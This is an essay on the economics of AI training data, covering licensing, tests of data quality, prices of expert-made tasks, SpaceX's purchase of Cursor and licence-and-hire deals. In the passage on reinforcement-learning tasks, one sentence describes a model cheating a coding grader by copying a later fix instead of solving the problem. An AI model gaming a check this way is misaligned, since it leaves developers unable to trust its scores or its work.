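The more companies want a dataset, the more revenue its owner gives up by selling to only one of them. Exclusivity is worth buying only if keeping the data from rivals earns the buyer more than the owner loses in other sales. That is most likely when the data has no close substitute, but then the owner probably knows this and can charge more.

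Rivals also keep the benefit of any content they trained on before an exclusive licence was signed, and many developers trained on the public web for years before they signed any licences. The law may weaken exclusivity further. OpenAI is arguing in court in New York that training on published articles is fair use. If it wins, competitors that obtain News Corp's articles lawfully may be able to train on them too, regardless of OpenAI's contract with News Corp. Exclusive rights would then be worth most for live feeds and unpublished material.

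Thomson Reuters has a stronger position than any of these licensees because it owns its headnotes and can refuse to let a competitor use them. A developer that wants the same control usually has to pay experts to create new data or buy a company that already owns such data.

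## How buyers measure and price data quality

A developer that orders new data from experts has to agree on a price before it knows how much the data will improve its model. The supplier could let the developer inspect the data first, but the developer might copy it.

### Why a buyer can't just look

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think this problem is worse for data than for physical goods, because someone who inspects a dataset can leave with a perfect copy.

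When buyers can't inspect data, bad data can drive out good. George Akerlof explained why in his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half of all suppliers spend $70,000 to make each dataset carefully, and each is worth $100,000 to a developer. The other half sell padded datasets worth $20,000. A developer that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. The careful suppliers would lose $10,000 on each sale, so they leave the market, and only the padded datasets remain.

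China's data market has some of these problems. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of large-model data") describes a 5 million yuan ($700,000) order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The subcontractors did careful work on the first 5% and padded the other 95%.

A buyer could also inspect every item without learning who owns the data or whether the seller has the right to sell it.

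### How buyers test data anyway

A buyer who sampled only the start of that order would have missed the padding, but could have found it almost at once in a random sample, provided they could recognise it. Random sampling is less reliable for detecting rare faults. If 5% of tasks have a wrong answer key, a random sample of 50 has about an 8% chance of containing none of the faulty tasks.

Free samples also give buyers data they can use. The Chinese technology outlet 硅星人 (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The fierce AI data companies"), reports that a developer can rework 100,000 purchased items into perhaps 300,000. A developer could do the same with free samples.

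A trial training run tests the data more directly. The buyer trains one small model on its usual mixture and another on the same mixture plus the supplier's data, then compares their scores. Engineers call this an ablation. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), big Chinese developers now run ablations on one supplier after another and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help.

One run with the new data and one without may not be enough to measure its value. If the data adds 2 points but the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the data could look useless or twice as good as it is. Eight runs with the data and eight without would reduce that standard deviation to 0.5 points. Even then, the result may not hold for a large model.

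Suppliers can also cheat on the test. Some sell "sprint packs" drawn from the same sources as public benchmarks, which raise a model's score without making it better at much else. Buyers therefore need private tests, and those tests have to be sound. 硅星人 notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems checked had serious faults. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate of serious faults was probably lower in the rest of the benchmark.

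Snorkel AI, a US supplier of training data, audits grading for mistakes by comparing the scores that two reviewers give the same answer. If the scores differ, the grading criteria are usually inconsistent, and Snorkel can then correct them (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

Reputation also helps, because a supplier that hopes for more orders has a reason not to pad the current one, especially when there are few buyers. Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes most of the growth of Surge, one of the biggest suppliers, to about 12 frontier developers, so losing even one would hurt the company.

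A buyer can also pay only for items that pass its checks, so the supplier bears the cost of bad work. The supplier may then concentrate on passing the checks, whether or not the items improve the model. A dishonest buyer could also reject good items and train on them anyway.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that grain traders once had similar disputes over quality, until official grades let them buy grain without inspecting it. Data will be harder to grade, because the same dataset can be worth a lot to one buyer and almost nothing to another.

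### What a dataset adds

The value of a dataset A to a buyer that already holds data H is

value of A = v(H and A) − v(H)

where v is the score of a model trained on the data in brackets. Suppose a model scores 60 without datasets A and B, 70 with either one, and 72 with both, because they overlap. A is worth 10 points to a buyer with neither dataset, but only 2 to a buyer that has B.

Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, values each dataset by its average contribution across every order in which the datasets could be added. Suppose datasets A and B each improve a model's score by 10 points alone and by 12 points together. Each adds 10 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 6. The two values add up to the full 12-point gain.

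This is a reasonable way to divide a payment between the owners of A and B, but a poor way to set the price for a particular buyer, because a buyer that already has B would pay for 6 points and gain only 2.

Shapley values can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong datasets. Suppose dataset C adds 5 points whatever else the buyer has, so its Shapley value is 5. A buyer who can afford two datasets and picks those with the highest Shapley values will take A and B and gain 12 points, but A and C would have added 15. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang et al., 2024) showed that without restrictions on how scores depend on the data, choosing by Data Shapley can be no better than choosing at random.

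Overlap also weakens the sellers' bargaining position. Suppose competing suppliers own A and B, and a buyer with neither dataset values each point at $1 million. Competition should push the price of each dataset down to about $2 million, because the buyer can refuse the more expensive one and lose only 2 points. The buyer then gets $12 million of value for $4 million. If one supplier owned both datasets, it could charge up to $12 million.

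So to set the right price, a supplier has to know what data its customer already has. This may be one reason why, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found, companies still negotiate most data deals one by one.

### Why exact valuation is impractical

Exact Shapley values require a trained model for every combination of datasets. Ten datasets have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. At $100,000 a run, valuing ten datasets would cost about $102 million.

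*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) describes several ways to approximate the value of individual texts. Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a given text were left out of its training data, using the same kind of calculation that adjusts the model during training. Another method, which takes less computation, looks for training texts that resemble the answer, but Kandpal and Raffel doubt that it is accurate enough to decide who gets paid. They consider many of the better methods too computationally demanding for large models.

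Choe and colleagues (2024), in *What is your data worth to GPT?*, made influence calculations up to 6,500 times faster than an earlier method, for a model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 1 billion tokens. But Olmo 3 used almost 6,000 times as many tokens in pre-training. The influence estimates may also be wrong. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests.

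A buyer can avoid much of this difficulty because it usually needs to know only whether a whole dataset is worth buying. It can find this out through ablation, without identifying which items helped. Dividing money fairly among thousands of authors is harder.

### What developers order from experts

Companies once paid people mainly to label data, for example by marking stop signs in photographs. Later, workers picked the better of two chatbot answers. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, now pays people with doctorates to write solutions and decide how to grade them.

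Much of the new demand is for reinforcement-learning tasks. In one example from 硅星人, a boss writes only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and needs help arranging it. The model has to use emails and a calendar to work out whom he means and when he is free, then plan the trip.

The supplier builds an imitation mailbox, calendar and booking system, and resets them after each attempt. A program can check the dates, but deciding whether the trip is well planned takes judgement, so experts write a rubric, a list of grading criteria that can run to 100 items or more.

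For the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such tasks. The table combines their prices with one from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and two that 硅星人 reports from China.

| What the developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A working replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| A replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
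| A record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($140–420) |
| A record of a complete piece of work (China) | About 10,000 yuan ($1,400) |

A task's value depends on the model being trained on it. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model can't learn which approach works better. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a model that makes 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a developer might discard the task. A $2,000 task can therefore be useful to one developer and too easy for another, and it loses value as models improve.

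The grader also has to be hard to cheat. A model asked to fix some code might look up the fix in a later version of the same project and get a high score without solving the problem.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), whose company, Mechanize, sells reinforcement learning tasks, argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay more for good ones. They expected that within a year, each attempt at a task would use about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per training run, each task would cost $480 to use in one run and $2,400 in five.

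On those numbers, a $200 task costs $2,600 in total and a $1,000 task costs $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 31% more from it. But $15 was the retail price of running xAI's Grok 4, and a developer's own costs may be lower. If the computing power costs $800, the model has to learn 80% more from the better task. The argument is sound in principle but weaker for a developer with cheap compute.

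### What suppliers earn and what experts are paid

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives the only figure for Surge's 2025 revenue, but that figure is less certain.

| Supplier | Latest revenue |
|---|---|
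| Mercor | $2 billion a year, at the rate for June 2026 |
| Surge | $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| Snorkel AI | $375 million a year, at the rate for September 2026 |

In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* by its chief executive, Foody (2026). The valuation is ten times its yearly revenue at June's rate. But Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work. Its gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects 56% by 2030, so investors may be counting on the company to become much more profitable.

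Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. If that pay is two-thirds of the price, the customer pays about $128 an hour, and an $800 task covers roughly six hours of work. Surge's platform DataAnnotation has advertised general work from about $20 an hour and coding from about $40. Kandpal and Raffel cite $1 to $50 an hour for annotation of all kinds in 2023.

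An hour of expert work therefore costs perhaps four times as much as an hour of general annotation. The difference per item is much larger because an expert may spend hours on one task. The Chinese records of users' actions cost hundreds of times as much as the padded items that subcontractors made for 1.5 to 3 yuan, though the two products are very different.

A high price doesn't guarantee that an expert did the work. 虎嗅网 reports that some experts in China merely lend their names to data. Handshake, a US supplier, employs about 800 experts full-time, which should make their work easier to supervise.

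### What it would cost to pay every author

Developers pay experts for new data but mostly pay nothing for the web text they use in pre-training. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to have people write that text from scratch. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A 70,000-word novel would then cost $150.

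Even at that rate, the text would have cost more than the training for all 64 models in the study, released between 2016 and 2024. It would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. For three of the ten companies in the study, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately kept their estimate low. By their method, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. Olmo 3's pre-training text would cost about $9.8 billion by the same method and $228 billion at the price HarperCollins gets for its books.

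But replacing something can cost far more than a buyer would pay for it. People wrote most of this text for reasons other than training AI, and any one writer's work adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of other words. A developer that had to pay writers would also order much less text and choose it more carefully. The estimate is better evidence of how much work developers got for free than of what the text would sell for.

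Probably no company could have built today's models by commissioning all the training data. Developers can afford commissioned data because they need so little of it. One training team told 硅星人 that in some specialist fields, 10,000 to 100,000 good items are enough to make a model fairly capable. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, 10,000 items would cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million.

### When competitors share a supplier

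A large developer can easily afford a few million dollars, so a lasting lead depends on exclusivity, as it does with content licences. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told 硅星人 that Mercor designs some datasets with one developer for that developer's exclusive use and delivers others to several customers.

Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. As with Shutterstock's images, the higher price would make up for lost sales to other developers.

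Even an exclusive contract may not keep everything private. Foody writes that Mercor's work for AI developers and for other businesses draws on the same experts and methods, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". A developer that teaches Mercor how to write better rubrics could therefore help Mercor's next customer, even if nobody else sees its data.

US suppliers also sell to Chinese developers. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that this data is powering Chinese models and that the US government could use existing law to stop the sales.

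China provided only about 2% of one supplier's quarterly revenue, according to a New York Post report cited in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Suppliers' sales to China may grow, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese model developers as customers.

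Application companies can also spread their advantage to others by selling data. The founder of one profitable Chinese company with a lot of usage data told 硅星人 that a friend at DeepSeek had advised him to stop building products and sell the data. He found the prices tempting. But if his product was good because of what he had learned from its users, selling their data could help a developer build a replacement.

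Two developers that buy the same tasks may not benefit equally. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, which it can reuse for later models, and that records of models' earlier attempts are used in later training. Each developer's records are proprietary, even when the replicas are available to everyone. A better model probably produces better records, and a developer with more compute can collect more of them.

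Sharing a supplier is also a security risk. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a breach. Because many developers use Mercor, one breach could expose the plans of several competitors.

Some developers now make more of their tasks themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps a developer's training priorities secret. The developer also keeps what it learns about making good tasks, at least until the people who know it leave.

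### Whether expert-made data is really labour

Two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to people for their time. 硅星人 reports that suppliers base their quotes largely on what an expert normally earns and how long the work takes. In these respects, buying expert-made data is much like hiring staff.

Unlike the expert's time, though, the finished task is nonrival, so the buyer can keep using it until its model outgrows it.

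Whether data gives a lasting advantage depends on how a rival could get something equivalent. A rival would have to buy twenty years of loan records or wait to accumulate its own, but it could match a set of legal tasks by hiring other lawyers. Foody says Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, and although few of them will suit any one task, a developer can usually replace one good lawyer with another. By this test, most expert-made data is closer to fairly ordinary labour.

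The people who decide what to order are harder to replace. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. 硅星人 reports, citing people familiar with DeepSeek, that 90% of the company's researchers do work related to data. If a developer gets more from the same suppliers than its rivals do, that may well be because its own researchers know which tasks the model needs and can tell when a dataset is bad.

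## Buying companies for their data

An AI developer can order legal tasks from a supplier such as Mercor, but only the company whose product a million programmers use has a record of how they work every day. A developer can try to license such data or buy the company, as SpaceX did in August 2026 when it paid $60 billion in shares for the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

### Why buy a company instead of a licence

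An AI company that buys another company can refuse to sell that company's data to anyone for as long as it likes. A licence, even an exclusive one, eventually runs out, and the seller can then raise the price or license the data to a competitor.

Ownership also secures new data, which matters because an archive loses value as it ages. A licensed feed would also supply new data, but it's hard to write a good contract for one because the buyer can't foresee everything it will want. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters most when contracts are incomplete like this, since the owner decides whatever a contract leaves open. Suppose a coding tool records only whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. An owner that also wants to know whether the code was still in use a month later can change the tool, while a licensee has to negotiate with the seller.

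A buyer can also benefit by keeping data from a rival, even if the data does little for the buyer's own models, but only if the rival has no other source. Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* describes Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as direct competitors of Cursor. Both companies can learn from how people use those tools, so losing access to Cursor's data probably did them little harm.

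The drawback is that the buyer has to pay for the whole business:

net cost of the data = price of the company − value of the rest of the business to the buyer

Suppose a company costs $1 billion, and everything except its data is worth $800 million to the buyer. The data then costs $200 million, which is a bargain if an exclusive licence would have cost $300 million. But if the sale drives customers away and the rest of the business is worth only $550 million afterwards, the data has cost $450 million. (These numbers are invented.)

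### Why a buyer may not be able to use the data

A company's privacy promises still apply after it is bought. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission warned both companies that WhatsApp still had to keep its promises to users. Two years later, WhatsApp changed its terms and began sharing some account data with Facebook. The European Commission then fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the merger review about whether Facebook could match accounts across the two services.

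Contracts with business customers can be stricter. SpaceX sells a version of its Grok chatbot to small and medium-sized organisations and promises that their data is "never used for training", according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Cursor has offered a privacy mode that keeps customers' code out of training. Big companies often have the most complicated software, which makes their data especially useful, but they are also the most likely to insist on such terms. A buyer therefore can't assume it may train on every user's data.

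Competition authorities can also restrict how a buyer uses the data. In 2019, Google agreed to buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. The European Commission approved the purchase in December 2020, but only after Google promised not to use European users' health data for advertising for at least ten years.

Users may also leave, and the buyer would then lose their revenue and future data. Granda thought Cursor's strongest competitive advantage was that programmers could choose whichever company's model worked best. He expected SpaceX to push them towards Grok, which could drive away the users who made Cursor valuable. Clubic's *xAi n'est pas mort* (2026) ("xAI isn't dead") likewise considers Cursor's loss of neutrality more important than the test scores of the first Grok model to use Cursor's data.

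Competing developers may also stop supplying their models. In 2025 Anthropic reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. By early December 2026 SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build", as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*. The new name makes the tool look less neutral, though it doesn't necessarily mean that users have fewer models to choose from.

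### How SpaceX bought Cursor

The start-up Anysphere, founded in 2022, built Cursor by adding AI to a modified version of Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Cursor relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In late 2025 Anysphere launched its own coding model, Composer, which Granda says the company trained on Cursor users' data.

In April 2026 Cursor was about to raise $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*. Cursor scrapped the round after SpaceX offered it a different deal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

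Under the April agreement, SpaceX provided computing power and worked with Cursor to improve models, including Grok. SpaceX also received an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If it decided not to buy, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred service fees.

SpaceX and Cursor began joint model training long before SpaceX owned Cursor. SpaceX supplied the chips, and Cursor contributed staff, datasets, prompts, code and technical documentation (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). By June, Cursor's employees had spent weeks in xAI's offices working on a joint model, Bloomberg reported (cited in The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*).

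SpaceX announced on 16 June, two trading days after listing its shares, that it would go ahead with the purchase. The merger agreement included a $4 billion fee tied to possible antitrust problems, Barchart reports. The companies had completed the regulatory procedures by 12 August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026), and the merger took effect two days later.

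SpaceX gave Cursor's owners about 391 million shares, equal to roughly 3% of its existing shares. It also replaced Cursor employees' 29.1 million unvested stock units and 44.4 million options with its own. The stock units were worth roughly $4 billion at the deal's implied share price, so part of the $60 billion price was an incentive for staff to stay.

### The reasons each company gave

SpaceX told investors that AI-assisted coding generates "context-rich, verifiable data". Cursor could supply programmers' prompts, their revisions and their decisions about how to structure software. SpaceX expected this data to improve Grok, and it also wanted its models to reach more programmers. According to The Next Web, Musk later claimed that newer versions of Grok had improved after training on "a lot" of Cursor data.

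Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX predicted that "physical infrastructure, not models, will be the primary competitive differentiator" for AI companies. A $60 billion price for a coding tool looks a little odd given that prediction, but a company with a lot of computing power also needs products that use it, and Cursor was one of the most popular.

Cursor put much more emphasis on computing power. In April it said it had wanted to train better models but was "bottlenecked by compute" (Cursor). When the sale was complete, it promised customers more capable models at lower cost and did not mention data. It had a reason not to, since some customers might dislike that their data had helped attract a buyer.

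Still, Cursor's explanation is plausible. It already had one of the best collections of coding data, but not enough chips to make full use of it. This fits the view that a data advantage is hard to sustain without compute.

Outside observers paid more attention to Cursor's staff. The Decoder notes that xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff and Musk had been moving people from Tesla and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. Morningstar's *SpaceX*, an analyst note on the deal, describes the purchase as a quick way to bring in a team that could refine Grok for coding.

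### How much of the price was for data

Cursor's data came with a fast-growing business. The figures in this table come from Nordqvist, SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

| What Cursor had | Size before the purchase | What SpaceX could already use |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $2.6 billion a year from businesses | None |
| Product and models | A code editor and the Composer models | Composer 2.5, in xAI's own coding tool |
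| Usage data | Over 1 million daily users | Datasets and prompts for joint training |
| Staff | More than 300 | Those working on joint models |
| Access to developers | Users at 67% of Fortune 500 companies | Cursor already offered xAI's models |

SpaceX therefore already had partial access to everything except the revenue. Buying Cursor made this access permanent, extended it to the whole company, and let SpaceX decide who else could have it.

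It is hard to tell from the price what the data was worth. Investors were willing to value Cursor at $50 billion as an independent company, which already included whatever its data was worth to Cursor itself. SpaceX agreed to pay $10 billion more. If the business keeps its full value under SpaceX, that $10 billion is the net cost of everything SpaceX hoped to gain beyond the existing business, including better data for Grok, more engineers and more users. If losing its neutrality makes the business worth a fifth less, the net cost doubles to $20 billion.

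SpaceX's decision to go ahead in June is even weaker evidence. It would have owed $10 billion if it had walked away, so buying Cursor cost it only $50 billion more. Investors already valued the business at about that much, so the purchase could have made sense even if SpaceX had no use for the data.

SpaceX also paid in shares that may have been overpriced. Morningstar estimated their fair value at $62 each, which would make the 391 million shares worth about $24 billion. But the $10 billion for walking away would have been due in cash. If Morningstar is right, buying Cursor was a much better deal for SpaceX than it appears from the headline price.

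### How the models ranked afterwards

Cursor's own model improved first, with the release of Composer 2.5 in May, after SpaceX reportedly gave Cursor access to tens of thousands of chips. SiliconANGLE reports that Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as for the previous version, so users' data can't account for all of the improvement.

The joint Grok models did well in the summer but fell behind again by November:

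| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (July) | Roughly level with Claude Opus 4.7 in coding |
| Grok 4.6 (August) | Tied for first with Claude Opus 5 on an index of agent tasks, at 59 points |
| Grok 4.6 (August) | First on CursorBench, with 70.8% to Claude Fable 5's 70.5% |
| Grok 4.8 (November, before release) | "Not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Musk |

The July result comes from 华尔街见闻's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌* ("Musk's Grok is back at the table"). The independent tester Artificial Analysis produces the agent index, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports the tie.

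CursorBench is weaker evidence because it is Cursor's own test, and SpaceX owned Cursor by the time Musk publicised the result. A model trained on Cursor's data may also do unusually well on tasks like those Cursor's users do. Grok's lead was only 0.3 percentage points. Many customers would care more about the difference in cost. Grok cost $2.81 a task and Fable 5 cost $17.32, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

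It's unclear how much Cursor's data contributed to these results. Grok 4.5 was three times as large as Grok 4.3, and Cursor's engineers were also helping. Cursor had announced in May that it and SpaceX were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, according to a post quoted in PulseAugur's *Completely New Cursor Model with SpaceX Coming Soon*. Any of these changes could have improved Grok without new data.

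An ablation that left out Cursor's data could separate these factors, but only SpaceX could run it. Outsiders can only compare finished models, which differ in all of these factors at once.

SpaceX released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 before it completed the purchase of Cursor, so both came out of the April partnership. If Cursor's data did improve them, that shows the value of access to the data, but it isn't evidence that SpaceX had to own Cursor.

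Musk made his remark about Grok 4.8 less than three months after Grok 4.6 tied for first place. He also predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Anthropic pays SpaceX more than $1 billion a month for computing power, so Musk had a commercial reason to be polite about Anthropic's models. But the remark could also have put customers off Grok, so it is some evidence that Grok was behind. Grok 4.8 could be much better than Grok 4.6 and still trail, because Anthropic had improved its models too. Data that Cursor has collected since August may also take months to reach a new model.

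Cursor's history is some evidence against a lasting data advantage. Cursor already had many users when Anthropic launched Claude Code, about a year before the April agreement. MBI Deep Dives reported that Anthropic's coding products were the most widely used by December 2025. So having more usage data didn't keep Cursor ahead, even in a field where such data should be especially valuable. But Anthropic had the separate advantage of making some of the best models Cursor relied on.

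### What company accounts can show

After an acquisition, US accounting rules require the buyer to divide the price among what it bought. The buyer records an asset such as technology or a customer relationship separately if it comes with a legal right or could be sold on its own. The rest of the price is goodwill, which always includes the workforce, however valuable the staff are.

In the buyer's accounts, a database that the acquired company could sell counts as a separate asset. But if privacy terms or customer contracts forbid selling the data, it may not qualify, and its value is then included in goodwill, along with the value of the staff.

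Nordqvist reports that SpaceX expected most of Cursor's $60 billion price, so more than $30 billion, to become goodwill. At the end of January, Cursor had $3.1 billion in assets, mostly cash, and $550 million in liabilities, a difference of about 4% of the price. The goodwill would cover the staff, future growth and any benefits of combining the two companies. Nobody could tell from the goodwill figure how much SpaceX paid for people and how much for data.

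The separately recorded assets can be more informative, because the buyer has to estimate how long each will remain useful and usually writes off its cost over that period. If a company writes off acquired technology over four years, that gives a rough idea of how fast its managers expect the advantage to erode, which is the d in the formula for the value of a lead.

US public companies don't write off goodwill on a schedule, but they must reduce it if the business turns out to be worth less than they recorded. A large write-down at Cursor would suggest that the purchase had disappointed, but it wouldn't show whether the problem was the data or the people.

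### How older purchases turned out

IBM made two big purchases to get data for Watson, its AI business. In 2015 it agreed to buy most of The Weather Company, though not its television channel, for a reported $2 billion or more. It wanted to combine weather data with other business data, for instance to help insurers and retailers prepare for storms. The purchase also gave IBM a continuing supply of new data from apps and weather stations.

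IBM sold its weather business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners in 2024 for roughly half what it had reportedly paid. Governments publish a lot of weather data for free, so IBM's rivals had a reasonable substitute. The data also led to a lawsuit in 2019, when the Los Angeles city attorney accused the operator of the Weather Channel app of misleading users about how it used their location data. The two sides later settled.

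IBM did worse with health data. It spent about $4 billion on several companies in 2015 and 2016, including $2.6 billion on Truven Health Analytics, and said it would have data on about 300 million patients. In 2022 it sold much of this business, also to Francisco Partners, for a reported price of just over $1 billion.

Many of the health records were insurance claims. A claim shows what a hospital charged for, but often not whether the patient got better, so even a very large number of claims may not be enough to train a model to recommend treatments. Watson's health products had problems of their own, and the companies IBM bought earned revenue while it owned them, so the fall in price is only a rough measure of the data's value.

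Google had more success with Waze, a navigation app it bought in 2013 for about $1 billion. Waze's users report accidents and road closures as they drive, and Google began showing these reports in Google Maps within about two months. It kept Waze as a separate app, which gave Waze's users less reason to leave. The data was live, and Google already had a product that could use it. But Google Maps was popular before the purchase, so it's hard to say how much of its later success was due to Waze.

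Systematic evidence is scarce. In *Big Tech Acquisitions* (2021), Pauline Affeldt and Reinhold Kesler followed more than 50 mobile apps after Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft bought them. About half of the apps shut down. The rest tended to become free and to ask for more permissions to use private information, as one would expect if the buyers wanted data. But Affeldt and Kesler could not tell whether the extra data made money. The apps that shut down could no longer collect new data, so their buyers probably wanted something else, such as the people who had built them.

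## Buying companies for their teams

A buyer that shuts down an app soon after acquiring it may have wanted only the people who built it. The technology industry calls buying a company for its staff an acqui-hire. Since 2024, big AI companies have often used a variation, the licence-and-hire deal, in which they license a start-up's technology and hire its key staff without buying the company. A whole team arrives at once, though each member can still resign.

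### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 was an early example. Inflection trained its own language models and ran a chatbot called Pi. Less than a year earlier, it had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. The most detailed public account of the deal is *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's competition authority, the CMA.

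Microsoft first offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and almost the whole team moved, including two of the founders, chief executive Mustafa Suleyman and chief scientist Karén Simonyan.

Microsoft then paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which Inflection still owned and could license to others. Microsoft said it needed the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.

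Finally, Microsoft increased Inflection's credit line and lent back some of the engineers it had just hired. Inflection's new staff needed their help because the company had lost so much know-how.

The CMA blacked out the prices, but the American Action Forum, a US think tank, puts them at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. The $650 million total was half of the $1.3 billion it had raised the previous year, so the deal alone could not have repaid that round in full, though Inflection may have had cash left.

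Employees who move receive their share of the deal through their pay at the new company. Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025 covered a non-exclusive licence and several years' pay for the new employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*. Board Stewardship's *Windsurf Co-Founders Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen & Team To Join Google DeepMind* reports that Windsurf's investors received money from the licence fee and kept their shares.

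### What remains of the start-up

The start-up survives as a legal entity, usually with a new chief executive and more modest goals. Inflection turned to business customers and limited free use of its chatbot, Pi. Adept, which built AI agents that operate software, had about 20 employees left after Amazon hired its founders in June 2024 (AWSInsider, *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept*, 2024).

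Character.AI, a chatbot company, made its general counsel interim chief executive after its founders moved to Google in August 2024. According to VentureBeat, most of its employees stayed, and the company planned to use outside models as well as its own. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* adds that the company would focus on fine-tuning and product development because others now offered good pre-trained models. Losing its research leaders made Character.AI more like an application company.

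Windsurf soon found another buyer. According to *The Weightless Architect* (2025), a Sandbox Labs AI blog post, about 230 of Windsurf's people joined Cognition, which makes AI software engineers.

### Why buyers don't buy the whole company

Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for the rest of Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. That may well be true, but Microsoft also had an incentive to say it, because the regulator was deciding whether it had bought a business.

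Competition law gives buyers another reason to license a company's technology and hire its team instead of buying the company. Large US mergers require advance notice to the government, but the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes that a licence-and-hire deal may not. If no notice is required, the buyer can get the team before a regulator has examined the effect on competition.

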